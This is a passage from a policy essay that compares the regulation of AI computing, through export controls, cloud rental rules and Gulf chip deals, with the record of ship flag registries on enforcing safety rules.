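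*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies take on duties for AI roughly like those banks have against money laundering. They would check who their largest customers were, keep records of big training runs, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The paper warned that if only one country required this, providers and customers might both go elsewhere, because data centres were already spread across many countries and customers could use them remotely. Governments that doubted the risks of AI might attract the business with light rules, as Ireland had attracted multinationals with low corporate tax. The paper acknowledged that nobody had measured how far companies would go to avoid oversight.

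As a remedy, it suggested a club of states. The United States and its allies controlled production of the most advanced chips, so they could refuse to export them to countries that did not supervise their data centres. Similarly, access to the American banking system already depends on following international standards against money laundering.

These predictions have not really been tested. Both papers took as their main example President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any known run had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it had given developers much reason to leave. The government never enforced Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, and formally scrapped it in November 2026, as Stan reported in *US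 curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Washington has since used access to chips as leverage, much as Heim and colleagues proposed, but to limit China's computing power, without requiring anyone to test a model for safety.

### What a race to lower standards requires

The fear behind all these warnings is a race to the bottom, in which states compete for business by weakening their rules. The race has four steps, and each depends on certain conditions.

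1. A strict state makes developers do something costly, such as pay for outside tests or wait for approval. The cost has to be greater than the cost of moving, and moving has to remove it, which it does not do if the rule is a condition of sale.
2. A lenient state leaves the rule out because it wants the fees, investment or jobs. These have to be worth more to it than the harm it expects to suffer and any penalties other states impose. A small state would probably bear little of the harm from a dangerous model, so the penalties matter most.
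3. Developers move their computing, or the whole company. The lenient state must have chips and power to offer. The developer's staff must be willing to move or able to work from where they are, and the strict state must be unable or unwilling to punish the parent company.
4. The strict state relaxes its rule to keep the business or win it back. It has to care more about the business than about the rule, and it must have no better answer, such as applying the rule to what its companies do abroad.

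In shipping, Norway and Denmark reached something like the fourth step when they opened their second registers. Whether competition among flags also lowered safety standards is a separate question. For AI, the third step is the easiest to check, because it leaves a record of companies using computers in places where the companies would otherwise have no reason to operate.

### Chinese developers and rented American chips

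The best-documented case is Chinese developers' use of data centres in Southeast Asia. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by registering a subsidiary in Singapore to buy the chips, much as a Greek shipping family registers a company in Liberia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended (BIS, 2026).

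The rule covered buying chips but not renting them. A Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips remotely, without importing any, if a non-Chinese company owned the data centre. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed cloud access among the ways round the controls. By late 2026, cloud access had become a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), and most of the data centres were in Southeast Asia.

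The companies involved include Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, which had budgeted for Nvidia chips and computing services for 2027. Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It is less clear how much of the region's capacity Chinese tenants were using. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. This is closer to smuggling than to choosing a flag, because the chips themselves had gone to China instead of being rented abroad.

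The tenants reacted quickly when they expected the rules to change. On 12 November, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described companies asking data-centre operators outside China to reserve capacity because the companies feared that a scandal at Nvidia would lead Washington to restrict rental. BIS issued such a rule four days later, and it came into force on 19 November. It applies based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides a significant amount of advanced computing to customers the rule covers. Data centres already serving those customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

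The rule affects customers well below the scale at which companies train leading models. Stan gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", or total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 15,840 units. If the aggregate is the sum over all the chips, about 760 H100s would reach the limit. Sastry and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations and assumed that chips achieve about 30% of their top speed. On those figures, 760 H100s would have needed almost three years to train it.

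Reuters reported that by 2 December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives. Moving to a more lenient country would hardly have helped them, because the American rule applies to data centres everywhere. The switch fits the view that they had gone to Southeast Asia for the chips rather than for its laws.

This case supports part of the warning. Large developers placed important computing in other countries for a legal reason, without moving their headquarters. A Chinese company could evidently use a Malaysian data centre from Beijing or Hangzhou, much as a shipowner can manage a Liberian-flagged ship from Athens. The practical conditions of the third step are therefore easier to meet than one might expect in an industry that depends on enormous buildings.

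The fourth step did not follow in the same way. Washington loosened one control in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China with case-by-case review. But it responded to the renting of more advanced chips abroad by extending the rule to cover rentals. It also required licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Few governments could do the same, since few control something that every host needs.

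A host that depends on imported chips, as Malaysia does, has little room to defend customers whom the supplier wants to exclude. Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) that, according to bankers there, about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled by 13 November, before the rule came out. Lenders may have feared that the data centres would lose Chinese tenants or not get their chips at all. The government said it was working with the United States and Singapore against chip smuggling.

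The Chinese companies were trying to get equipment that American law kept from them at home, not to avoid safety tests or audits. A company will put up with a lot of inconvenience for equipment it cannot otherwise have, but a safety rule would usually be a much smaller burden than going without that equipment. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million in rented computing. If outside testing added 2% to a $100 million bill, a developer would save $2 million by avoiding it, and a slightly cheaper electricity contract could save as much. Delay might matter more than the cost of the tests, because rivals release new models so often that a few months can be a long time.

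### What else decides where computing goes

Many developers have commercial reasons to go abroad, such as the electricity and state finance offered with the proposed Saudi hubs, and these can be hard to separate from legal reasons. The clearest evidence would come from comparing places with similar electricity prices and access to chips but different safety rules. Heim and colleagues called for similar research on the "elasticity" of the AI and computing markets, meaning how strongly companies respond to a change in the rules.

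*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on AI and copyright. OpenAI said that companies decide where to train models on the basis of "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Two of these three factors are legal, which seems to support the warning that developers will shop for lax law. But OpenAI was asking for copyright rules that would make training easier, so it had good reason to stress the legal factors, which the government can change.

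Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation that supports start-ups, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. That is a large share, but founders can consider a move without committing to it. The figure also concerns headquarters, which need not be in the same country as a company's computing. Tech Nation's submission linked the wider departure of companies to shortages of specialist staff and of capital for growing firms, which a weaker safety rule would do little to fix.

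In 2023, OpenAI and Baidu both met regulators' conditions to reach customers they wanted. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data-protection authority objected to how it handled personal data, and restored the service about a month later, after making changes. In China, Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment, according to Abiri. Moving Baidu's computers abroad would not have helped, because the Chinese rule covers services offered to the public in China. Neither rule was mainly about catastrophic risk, but a safety rule attached to sales would probably work the same way.

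### Threats to leave

Abiri concludes that companies use the prospect of leaving as a lobbying argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which includes the claim that even modest rules slow developers down and drive away talent and capital. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "regulatory arbitrage" that would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. It gave this as a reason to regulate less, whereas Nussbaum made much the same prediction to show that states would have to cooperate on enforcement.

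Companies have not always carried out such threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy more than on digital regulation.

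Abiri is less convincing when he argues that regulation attracts business. His main financial example is a British scheme that lets new companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. But the scheme also shortened the wait for authorisation, so its success may only show that companies like quick approval. A developer facing a long and expensive safety review could conclude from the same example that it should go elsewhere.

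A threat to move may also be real even if the company making it stands to gain. The Chinese case shows that developers can place computing abroad quickly when they have a good enough reason, and a government deciding on a new rule cannot be sure whether a company is bluffing. If it believes the threat, it may weaken the rule before any developer has moved. The first and fourth steps of the race would then happen without the third, and a count of relocations would not show this effect.

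Governments may already be relaxing AI rules in a similar way, although the motive seems to be more fear of foreign rivals than fear that developers will leave. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, his adviser David Sacks defended the decision by saying that the order had hampered American companies while China faced no such constraint. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. The European Commission asked in April 2025 how it could lighten the AI Act's burden on start-ups. Norway and Denmark opened their second registers after shipowners had begun to leave, but governments have loosened AI rules, or proposed to, without waiting for developers to leave.

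## The case that compute cannot escape as ships did

Developers may have fewer places to go than some governments fear. A shipowner can move a vessel to another flag in days and keep it trading with the same crew and cargo. A large data centre is fixed to its site, may need as much electricity as a city, and depends on chips from a few suppliers. On this view, Panama and Liberia could sell their flags only because ships, unlike data centres, can change jurisdiction easily.

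### What keeps a data centre in place

A shipowner who dislikes a new fee or a stricter survey can threaten to move to another register, which gives the owner bargaining power. The owner of a data centre can make such a threat only before construction. Afterwards, if the host government raises taxes or adds rules, the owner has to accept them, sell the building or abandon it. Governments therefore do not compete for existing data centres as registers constantly compete for each other's ships, although they may still compete hard for new ones. Investors who expect a host to tighten its terms later will also give less weight to its promises of light regulation.

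Electricity limits which states can compete to host AI compute. Even a landlocked state can open a ship register. A host for the most advanced AI needs reliable power, often gigawatts of it, along with a high-capacity grid connection, cooling systems and skilled builders, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Getting the power and the connection can take years in some parts of the United States, even though the country is one of the faster places to get them. G42 and American companies are building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi under a partnership that the Emirati and US governments announced in May 2025. Its first 500 megawatts, a tenth of the total, were due in 2026, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), written by the Emirati commercial attaché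 in Washington.

This removes the easy entry that let so many small states into the flag business. A strict government trying to close off lenient hosts would have fairly few countries to deal with. But a small state could still act as the guest state, which only has to supply the law.

Data centre operators depend on chip makers for longer than shipowners depend on shipyards. Once a yard has delivered a ship, the yard's government normally cannot control who charters it, and the ship may trade for 25 years. A data centre that trains leading models needs new chips every few years, and the best come from a few companies that need American permission to sell to many buyers. The US government can therefore set new conditions each time the operator buys more.

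Unlike a ship, a data centre also cannot be moved away from a war. On 1 March 2026, in response to the American military operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

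If that was the reason, the attackers cared who used the building and for what, not whose law covered the files in it. Owners can build underground or buy air defences, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. A shipping company can use extra fuel and time to send its vessels round a war zone, whereas a developer whose compute is in one has to find spare capacity somewhere else.

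### Who runs the data centres

Governments can also regulate data centres through the nationality of the companies that run them. International law lets a state regulate what its own companies do abroad, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt may have to obey both Germany and the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could regulate in this way.

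In the second and third quarters of 2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They followed up unclear answers with ordinary searches and checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of investment. Few projects had disclosed chip counts, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

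Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. The table shows the shares they found. "AI projects" are those that public sources linked to AI.

| Operator | All projects | Value of all projects | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
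| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Excluding projects with no known operator raises the American share of value to about 75%. Counting hardware supply, American companies had some role in 93% of the AI projects by value, and every AI project with disclosed processor details used American designs.

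The researchers then combined their result with an estimate by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76% of world capacity that Washington could claim some authority over. The same calculation gives up to 80% for AI data centres, assuming that the United States has the same share of AI capacity as of all capacity.

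These figures are rough, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. China discloses little about its data centres, which may make the American share look too large. Asking about partnerships with large companies may also have turned up more American cloud deals than a neutral search would have. But the data end before the Gulf agreements of May 2025, which gave American companies a large part in building and running new sites. Even if the true figure were 60%, no state has a comparable hold on merchant shipping, where owners, managers, insurers and flags are spread over many countries.

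In a data zone, therefore, states other than the host and guest may also have a claim over the data. Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Bahrain, and a customer's content there comes under the law of a small guest state. Bahrain has promised to respect that state's courts, but the company that controls the machines is still subject to US law. The United States and China both already have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it.

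A government that claims authority over a company may still fail to control it, because the company might resist or the host country might forbid it to comply. Richardson and colleagues expect Washington to have to negotiate such claims with host governments. They also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If export controls stopped working there, the United States would have few ways to influence those projects other than diplomacy.

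### The conditions on chips for the Gulf

The US government has used its control of chips most openly in the two Gulf states with the largest AI plans. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS, the export-control bureau, would monitor compliance, but it did not list the requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's policy brief *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing them.

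In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries and let Emirati government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Private companies and government-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. Under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS approves commercial buyers by name, and both the recipient of the chips and every end user must have approval. The UAE's new status would have ended enforcement of the licence requirement for most buyers there, so BIS added an exception to keep the requirement in force.

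Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list on the unusual condition that they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on it. BIS didn't define that phrase in the explanation it published with the rule. If incorporating in Delaware is enough, the condition may change little, but a requirement to move headquarters would bring the companies much further under American authority. Either way, the condition reverses the shipping model. Liberia lets foreign owners take on its nationality because it wants their fees, whereas the United States is asking foreign companies to become American in return for equipment they can't easily get elsewhere.

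G42 has also offered to let American officials see how it uses the chips. Its "Common Operating Picture" is meant to track every workload on its clusters cryptographically and show in real time that their use complies with American and Emirati law. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes this as a pilot and quotes the American official Jacob Helberg, who calls it voluntary. Almheiri writes as if it already gives American partners continuous oversight. Both accounts come from the Emirati government, which wants more chips, so the embassy's more modest account seems safer to rely on.

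If the system works as described, US officials will know more about G42's customers than many flag states know about the owners of their ships. But its purpose is to show who is using the chips. Officials could know that an approved American developer is running a large job without knowing whether the model it is training is dangerous. An earlier agreement between G42 and Microsoft, from April 2024, includes standards for "responsible AI" along with cybersecurity and export controls, though the embassy's summary gives no details of them.

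### Orders and threats from Washington in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict access to a finished model as well as to chips. It ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it arrived that afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all customers the same day.

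Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the problem was too narrow to justify a recall, but complied. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It adds that companies may also have to block indirect access, for example through software that sends requests to the model automatically.

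Anthropic could not have escaped the order by renting computers in Bahrain, because the order restricted who could use the models and bound a company whose managers and staff were within the government's reach. Article 94 gives no such power to a state that suspects a flag state of neglecting a ship. But the order also worked because Anthropic kept control of the models and customers reached them through its service. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, no order could have recalled them.

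At a news conference on 20 November, President Trump said that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries, then said that they could but would pay a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump singled out a planned site in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow. Trump gave no tax rate or starting date and did not say which companies would have to pay.

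The threat was a remark, not an order or a bill, and it concerned data centres in general, not only those for AI. Trump said that he had not yet discussed it with his officials. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the July rule, which had made it easier for American AI companies to equip their subsidiaries in the UAE. Still, three days later the business publication MEED judged in *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) that the threat added political risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

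Such a tax might even weaken the American position. It would discourage Amazon or Microsoft from building in the Gulf but would not by itself stop G42 or Humain, and Washington has one fewer means of control over a data centre run by a Gulf company. Richardson and colleagues instead suggest encouraging American companies to keep running data centres in strategically important places.

### What can still move

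Much of this argument is about the owners of buildings, but a developer looking for a lenient law may only be a tenant. In Bahrain, a tenant could sign its next contract through a subsidiary in another approved state without moving any machines. American chip rules partly guard against this because they also depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a headquarters can move too. Moving it would be a bigger step than forming a subsidiary, since the managers and many of the engineers might have to go. The July rule gives the two Emirati companies about nine months to become American, so BIS evidently thinks a company can change nationality fairly quickly, at least in that direction.

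Tenants can also switch data centres faster than a ship can cross an ocean. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy to another country in about 27 minutes. The developer would then need enough chips at the other end, but running a finished model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training it did.

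A training run is harder to move because only the largest sites can handle it. But Brookings notes that training depends much less on location than answering users' queries, which works better near the users. A rule about training would therefore apply to the work that developers could most easily place far from their customers, provided that they could find a big enough data centre. Brookings also says that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, though some larger processors are much harder to steal.

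Control through chips also depends on American policy, which has changed several times in two years, and on American chips staying ahead. Richardson and colleagues warn that other countries may adopt substitutes or rearrange their supply chains. Chinese companies have begun to shift some spending to domestic chips, and every new condition gives other buyers a reason to consider alternatives. The Emirati ambassador says that the UAE is not hedging, but a less favoured government might. A developer that wanted to avoid a safety rule might accept chips worse than Nvidia's best, even if training were slower or more expensive.

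The most serious objection is that a state can control compute without wanting strict rules for it. The Trump administration has made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy, although it acts against particular companies without clear general rules, as Axios' *AI+ Government* describes. In August 2026 it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The government therefore does intervene, but on terms that may have little to do with what another country considers safe.

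Fixed buildings and scarce chips make it hard for computing to escape US control, but they do much less to prevent regulatory flight from other countries. A European or Asian government that required outside tests before training would have no such hold over a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and would need Washington's help to stop a developer from going there. The explanation published with the July rule is about keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands and does not mention testing AI models.

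## How well open registries have enforced the rules

Governments have competed for foreign ships for about a century, so shipping offers some evidence of what happens to safety rules when states charge foreigners to operate under their law. The US Federal Maritime Commission made the usual charge against open registries in its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), writing that some countries are in a "race to the bottom" and earn fees by flagging ships with little or no oversight. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), which represents shipowners' associations, replied that the six largest open registries have ratified all the principal conventions and outperform some national registries in rich countries. The two organisations are partly describing different registries. They also have different rules in mind, since a registry can enforce lifeboat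 rules strictly while requiring almost no information about who owns the ship.

### Who checks the ships

A flag state's main duties under Article 94 are to survey ships, certify them, investigate serious accidents, and punish owners or officers who break the rules. Most of the technical standards are in treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. A flag state must also audit the safety system of each ship's management company, on shore and on board. The company then gets a certificate that the International Chamber of Shipping calls "in effect, a license to operate".

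Most flag states leave much of the surveying and certifying to classification societies. These private bodies grew up in eighteenth-century England to protect the interests of insurers and owners, who needed to know which ships were sound. Today the process usually works like this:

1. The owner picks a society, which checks the ship's design and construction against the society's own rules. Insurers and banks normally insist on this.
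2. The flag state authorises the society to check the ship against the IMO treaties too, and to issue the treaty certificates in the state's name.
3. Surveyors return every year and do a much more thorough survey every five years. The owner pays.
4. If they find a serious fault, they can set a deadline for repairs or withdraw the certificates, and the ship cannot legally trade without them.

Shipowners can usually choose among several approved classification societies and switch later, so a society whose surveyors are too strict may lose customers. The leading societies limit this by refusing to take on a ship until its owner has made the repairs that the previous society ordered. They also have a reputation to protect, because insurers give little weight to certificates from a society that passes bad ships. But the owner of a very poor ship can look for a society outside the leading group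 and a flag that accepts its certificates.

Traditional maritime states delegate inspections too. In the 1990s Canada proposed handing inspections of Canadian ships to classification societies, which would free government inspectors to check foreign ships in its ports. Brooks (1995), in *The Privatization of Ship Safety*, called this the privatisation of a public duty and compared it with practice in the United States, Australia and Britain. Liberia's reliance on private surveyors is therefore not unusual, but having a private company run the registry that supervises them is more so. LISCR and International Registries, the contractors for Liberia and the Marshall Islands, presumably both earn more when more ships join. Shipowners pay the surveyors and support the registry through fees, so none of these parties depends for income on the people whose beaches a bad tanker might pollute.

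The flag state keeps more of the responsibility for investigation and punishment. It can fine an owner, suspend an officer's licence or strike the ship off the register. Striking a ship off rids the registry of the problem but may leave others to deal with it, since the owner can apply for another flag.

### Three tanker disasters

The Liberian-flagged tanker Torrey Canyon hit rocks off Cornwall in March 1967 with about 120,000 tons of crude oil aboard. A Bermuda-based company owned it, the Union Oil Company of California leased it, BP had chartered it for the voyage, and the master was Italian. Liberia held an inquiry, blamed the master and took away his licence. That was roughly what a flag state was supposed to do, but it did nothing to pay for cleaning the British and French coasts. To get compensation, Britain had to find one of the owner's assets, so it arrested a sister ship, the Lake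 Palourde, in Singapore. The owners eventually paid Britain and France £3 million. If they had put each tanker in a separate company, as many owners now do, Britain would have had no sister ship to arrest.

In December 1999 the Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany. According to the ITF's *Flag state performance*, nobody could trace the ship's owner until the owner came forward, and Malta avoided any share of the responsibility. But French courts convicted the Italian classification society RINA, which had surveyed the ship, and the oil company Total, which had chartered it, of causing pollution. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA had claimed immunity because it issued certificates on Malta's behalf. If the courts had accepted this, a state could have delegated its duties to a private company and passed on its protection from lawsuits as well.

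The Prestige sank off Galicia in November 2002 while carrying 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It had a Bahamian flag, a Liberian registered owner, a Greek operator and a British insurer, according to Coastal Care's *Countries With Poor Marine Safety Records Linked to Oil Spill Vessels* (2014). Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the ship, in New York and lost in 2012 because the courts found that Spain had not shown recklessness. RINA and the American Bureau of Shipping did much the same job, but their chance of being held liable depended heavily on where the case was heard.

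In each case the flag state was far from both the owner and the victims, and had little to lose from the spill. Coastal states found ways to act without relying on it. After the Torrey Canyon they agreed a treaty that made tanker owners liable without proof of fault and required them to carry insurance, so that victims could claim from an insurer even if the owner was hard to find. According to Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State*, such disasters and the difficulty of holding a one-ship company liable also pushed governments towards inspecting foreign ships in their own ports.

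Three wrecks cannot show that open registries were more dangerous than other flags. Open registries had a large share of the world's tankers, so they would have had many of the accidents anyway. The Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, was an American ship. The Federal Maritime Commission linked flags of convenience to the container ship Dali, which brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, but this is even weaker evidence because the ship was then under the flag of Singapore, which is not on the ITF's list.

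### Accident records by flag

A fair comparison requires accident rates, which Alderton and Winchester (2002) calculated in *Flag states and safety* from the Lloyd's casualty database for 1997 to 1999. Flags of convenience had a worse record than either national flags or second registers such as Norway's. But they varied widely, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to do badly. Alderton and Winchester blamed the profit motive behind those registries. Another possible explanation is that a new registry attracts old ships that other registries no longer want, and old ships have more accidents under any flag. That isn't much of an excuse for the registry, because it chose to accept them.

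The same two Cardiff University researchers also graded what registries did to supervise ships. *Flag State Audit 2003* (Winchester and Alderton, 2003) graded 37 flags from A to E in each of five areas and sorted them into four bands. The table gives examples from each band.

| Regulatory capacity | Flags |
|---|---|
| High | Norway, Britain, the Netherlands, the Philippines, and the Danish, German and Norwegian second registers |
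| Good | Singapore, Hong Kong, Cyprus, Bermuda, Russia, Turkey |
| Modest | Liberia, Panama, Marshall Islands, Bahamas, Malta, Bolivia, Equatorial Guinea |
| Poor | Cambodia, St Vincent and the Grenadines |

The ITF commissioned the first version in 1999, let its member unions comment on it, and gave up the copyright in 2002. Winchester and Alderton then repeated the whole audit. They gave seafarers' conditions the same weight as technical matters, so a "modest" grade does not mean that a flag's ships were unsafe. This weighting probably counted against Liberia and Panama. The results did not always suit the unions, since Germany's second register, which the ITF lists as a flag of convenience, came out in the top band.

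Winchester's account of the market is perhaps more useful than the grades. In this account, established open registries such as Panama and Liberia had begun to turn away ships they considered too risky. Registries such as Cambodia and Equatorial Guinea accepted those ships, which kept working for longer with almost no regulation, because a new registry could make money from them.

*Large-scale oil spills and flag-use within the global tanker fleet* (Miller, Tooley and Sumaila, 2014) compares the flags of the ships in the 100 largest tanker spills with the flags of the whole tanker fleet. According to the University of British Columbia, more than half of the ships in the spills had the flags of states that consistently fail to meet international standards, compared with one-third of the fleet. Taken at face value, these figures imply that ships with those flags had large spills at about twice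 the rate of other tankers. But the spills happened over three decades and the fleet figure is for a single recent date, so the gap would shrink if these flags used to have a larger share of the world's tankers. The paper's category, "flags of non-compliance", is also not the same as open registries, since a national registry can neglect its ships too.

Age and flag are hard to separate in other data as well. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data company, examined casualties in a fleet of 86,000 vessels in 2011 and found many in the eastern Mediterranean and Black Sea. Maritime Professional reports two suggested causes: ships there averaged more than 20 years old, and a relatively high share had doubtful flags, such as those of Cambodia, Togo, Comoros and North Korea. In Norway, Nævestad (2016) used four methods and concluded that the flag is only one of several risk factors. Ships under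 newer flags of convenience had a higher risk, and multinational crews seemed more prone to dangerous misunderstandings. But there were signs that ships under flags of convenience did better than nationally flagged ships on some other factors.

Shipping as a whole has become much safer. Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024) reports that the world fleet lost around 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and 26 in 2023. The insurer's later *$125 billion in vessel and cargo value awaits passage* revises the counts, giving an average of 111 losses a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025. Neither set of figures compares flags, and better ships and navigation equipment probably explain much of the improvement. Still, losses fell by nearly nine-tenths while more than half the world's tonnage ended up under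 open flags, which would be surprising if competition among registries had reduced safety across the industry.

*Flagging Standards* (DeSombre 2006) offers the best explanation of this mixed record. DeSombre found that states and ship owners were competing for "the middle ground" rather than the bottom. Low standards save an owner money, but the saving disappears if ports detain the ship, dockworkers refuse to unload it or buyers reject its cargo. Open registries therefore had to raise their standards to keep customers, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat when they set up second registers. The pressure to improve depends on outsiders who can deny a substandard ship something its owner wants, so a registry whose customers don't need those ports or buyers has much less reason to raise its standards.

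### Whether a small state can control a large fleet

In 1970 the Rochdale committee listed a lack of power and administrative machinery among the marks of a flag of convenience. People then tended to think that controlling a merchant fleet took consulates, ports and a navy. A registry can now exercise most of that control even if its ships never visit the country whose flag they fly. It can use offices in a few shipping centres, reputable classification societies and information from other governments, and it can strike off ships that fail to meet the rules.

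Liberia and the Marshall Islands have shown that open registries can enforce the rules. Both are on a recent white list of well-performing flags, according to Shipping Australia's *New flag performance rankings reveal false narratives of nationalists and anti-shipping lobbies*. Liberia's registry has asked the Federal Maritime Commission to stop using the term "flag of convenience", as FreightWaves' *Liberian flag challenges ‘flags of convenience’* reports. The term now seems unfair as a description of how well the registry checks hulls and engines.

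If a small state can control ships in this way, a registry that doesn't is probably unwilling rather than unable. Cambodia could have hired the same surveyors as Liberia. But the Global Maritime Forum notes that flag states often face little or no penalty for failing to enforce the rules, and a registry that removes a ship loses a fee.

The International Chamber of Shipping says that reputation is what owners look for most in a flag. The Chamber represents shipowners, who are the registries' customers, and has reason to play down taxes and crew costs as motives, but its explanation is plausible, if incomplete. Ships under a poorly regarded flag get more frequent inspections, and their owners may have to pay more for insurance. The Chamber concedes that the quality of some open registries caused "legitimate concerns" when they expanded in the 1980s, and it credits IMO reforms and port inspections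 with much of the improvement since. Liberia's good record is therefore stronger evidence that a small registry can enforce rules under outside pressure than that registries would have done so without it.

### Labour, tax and ownership

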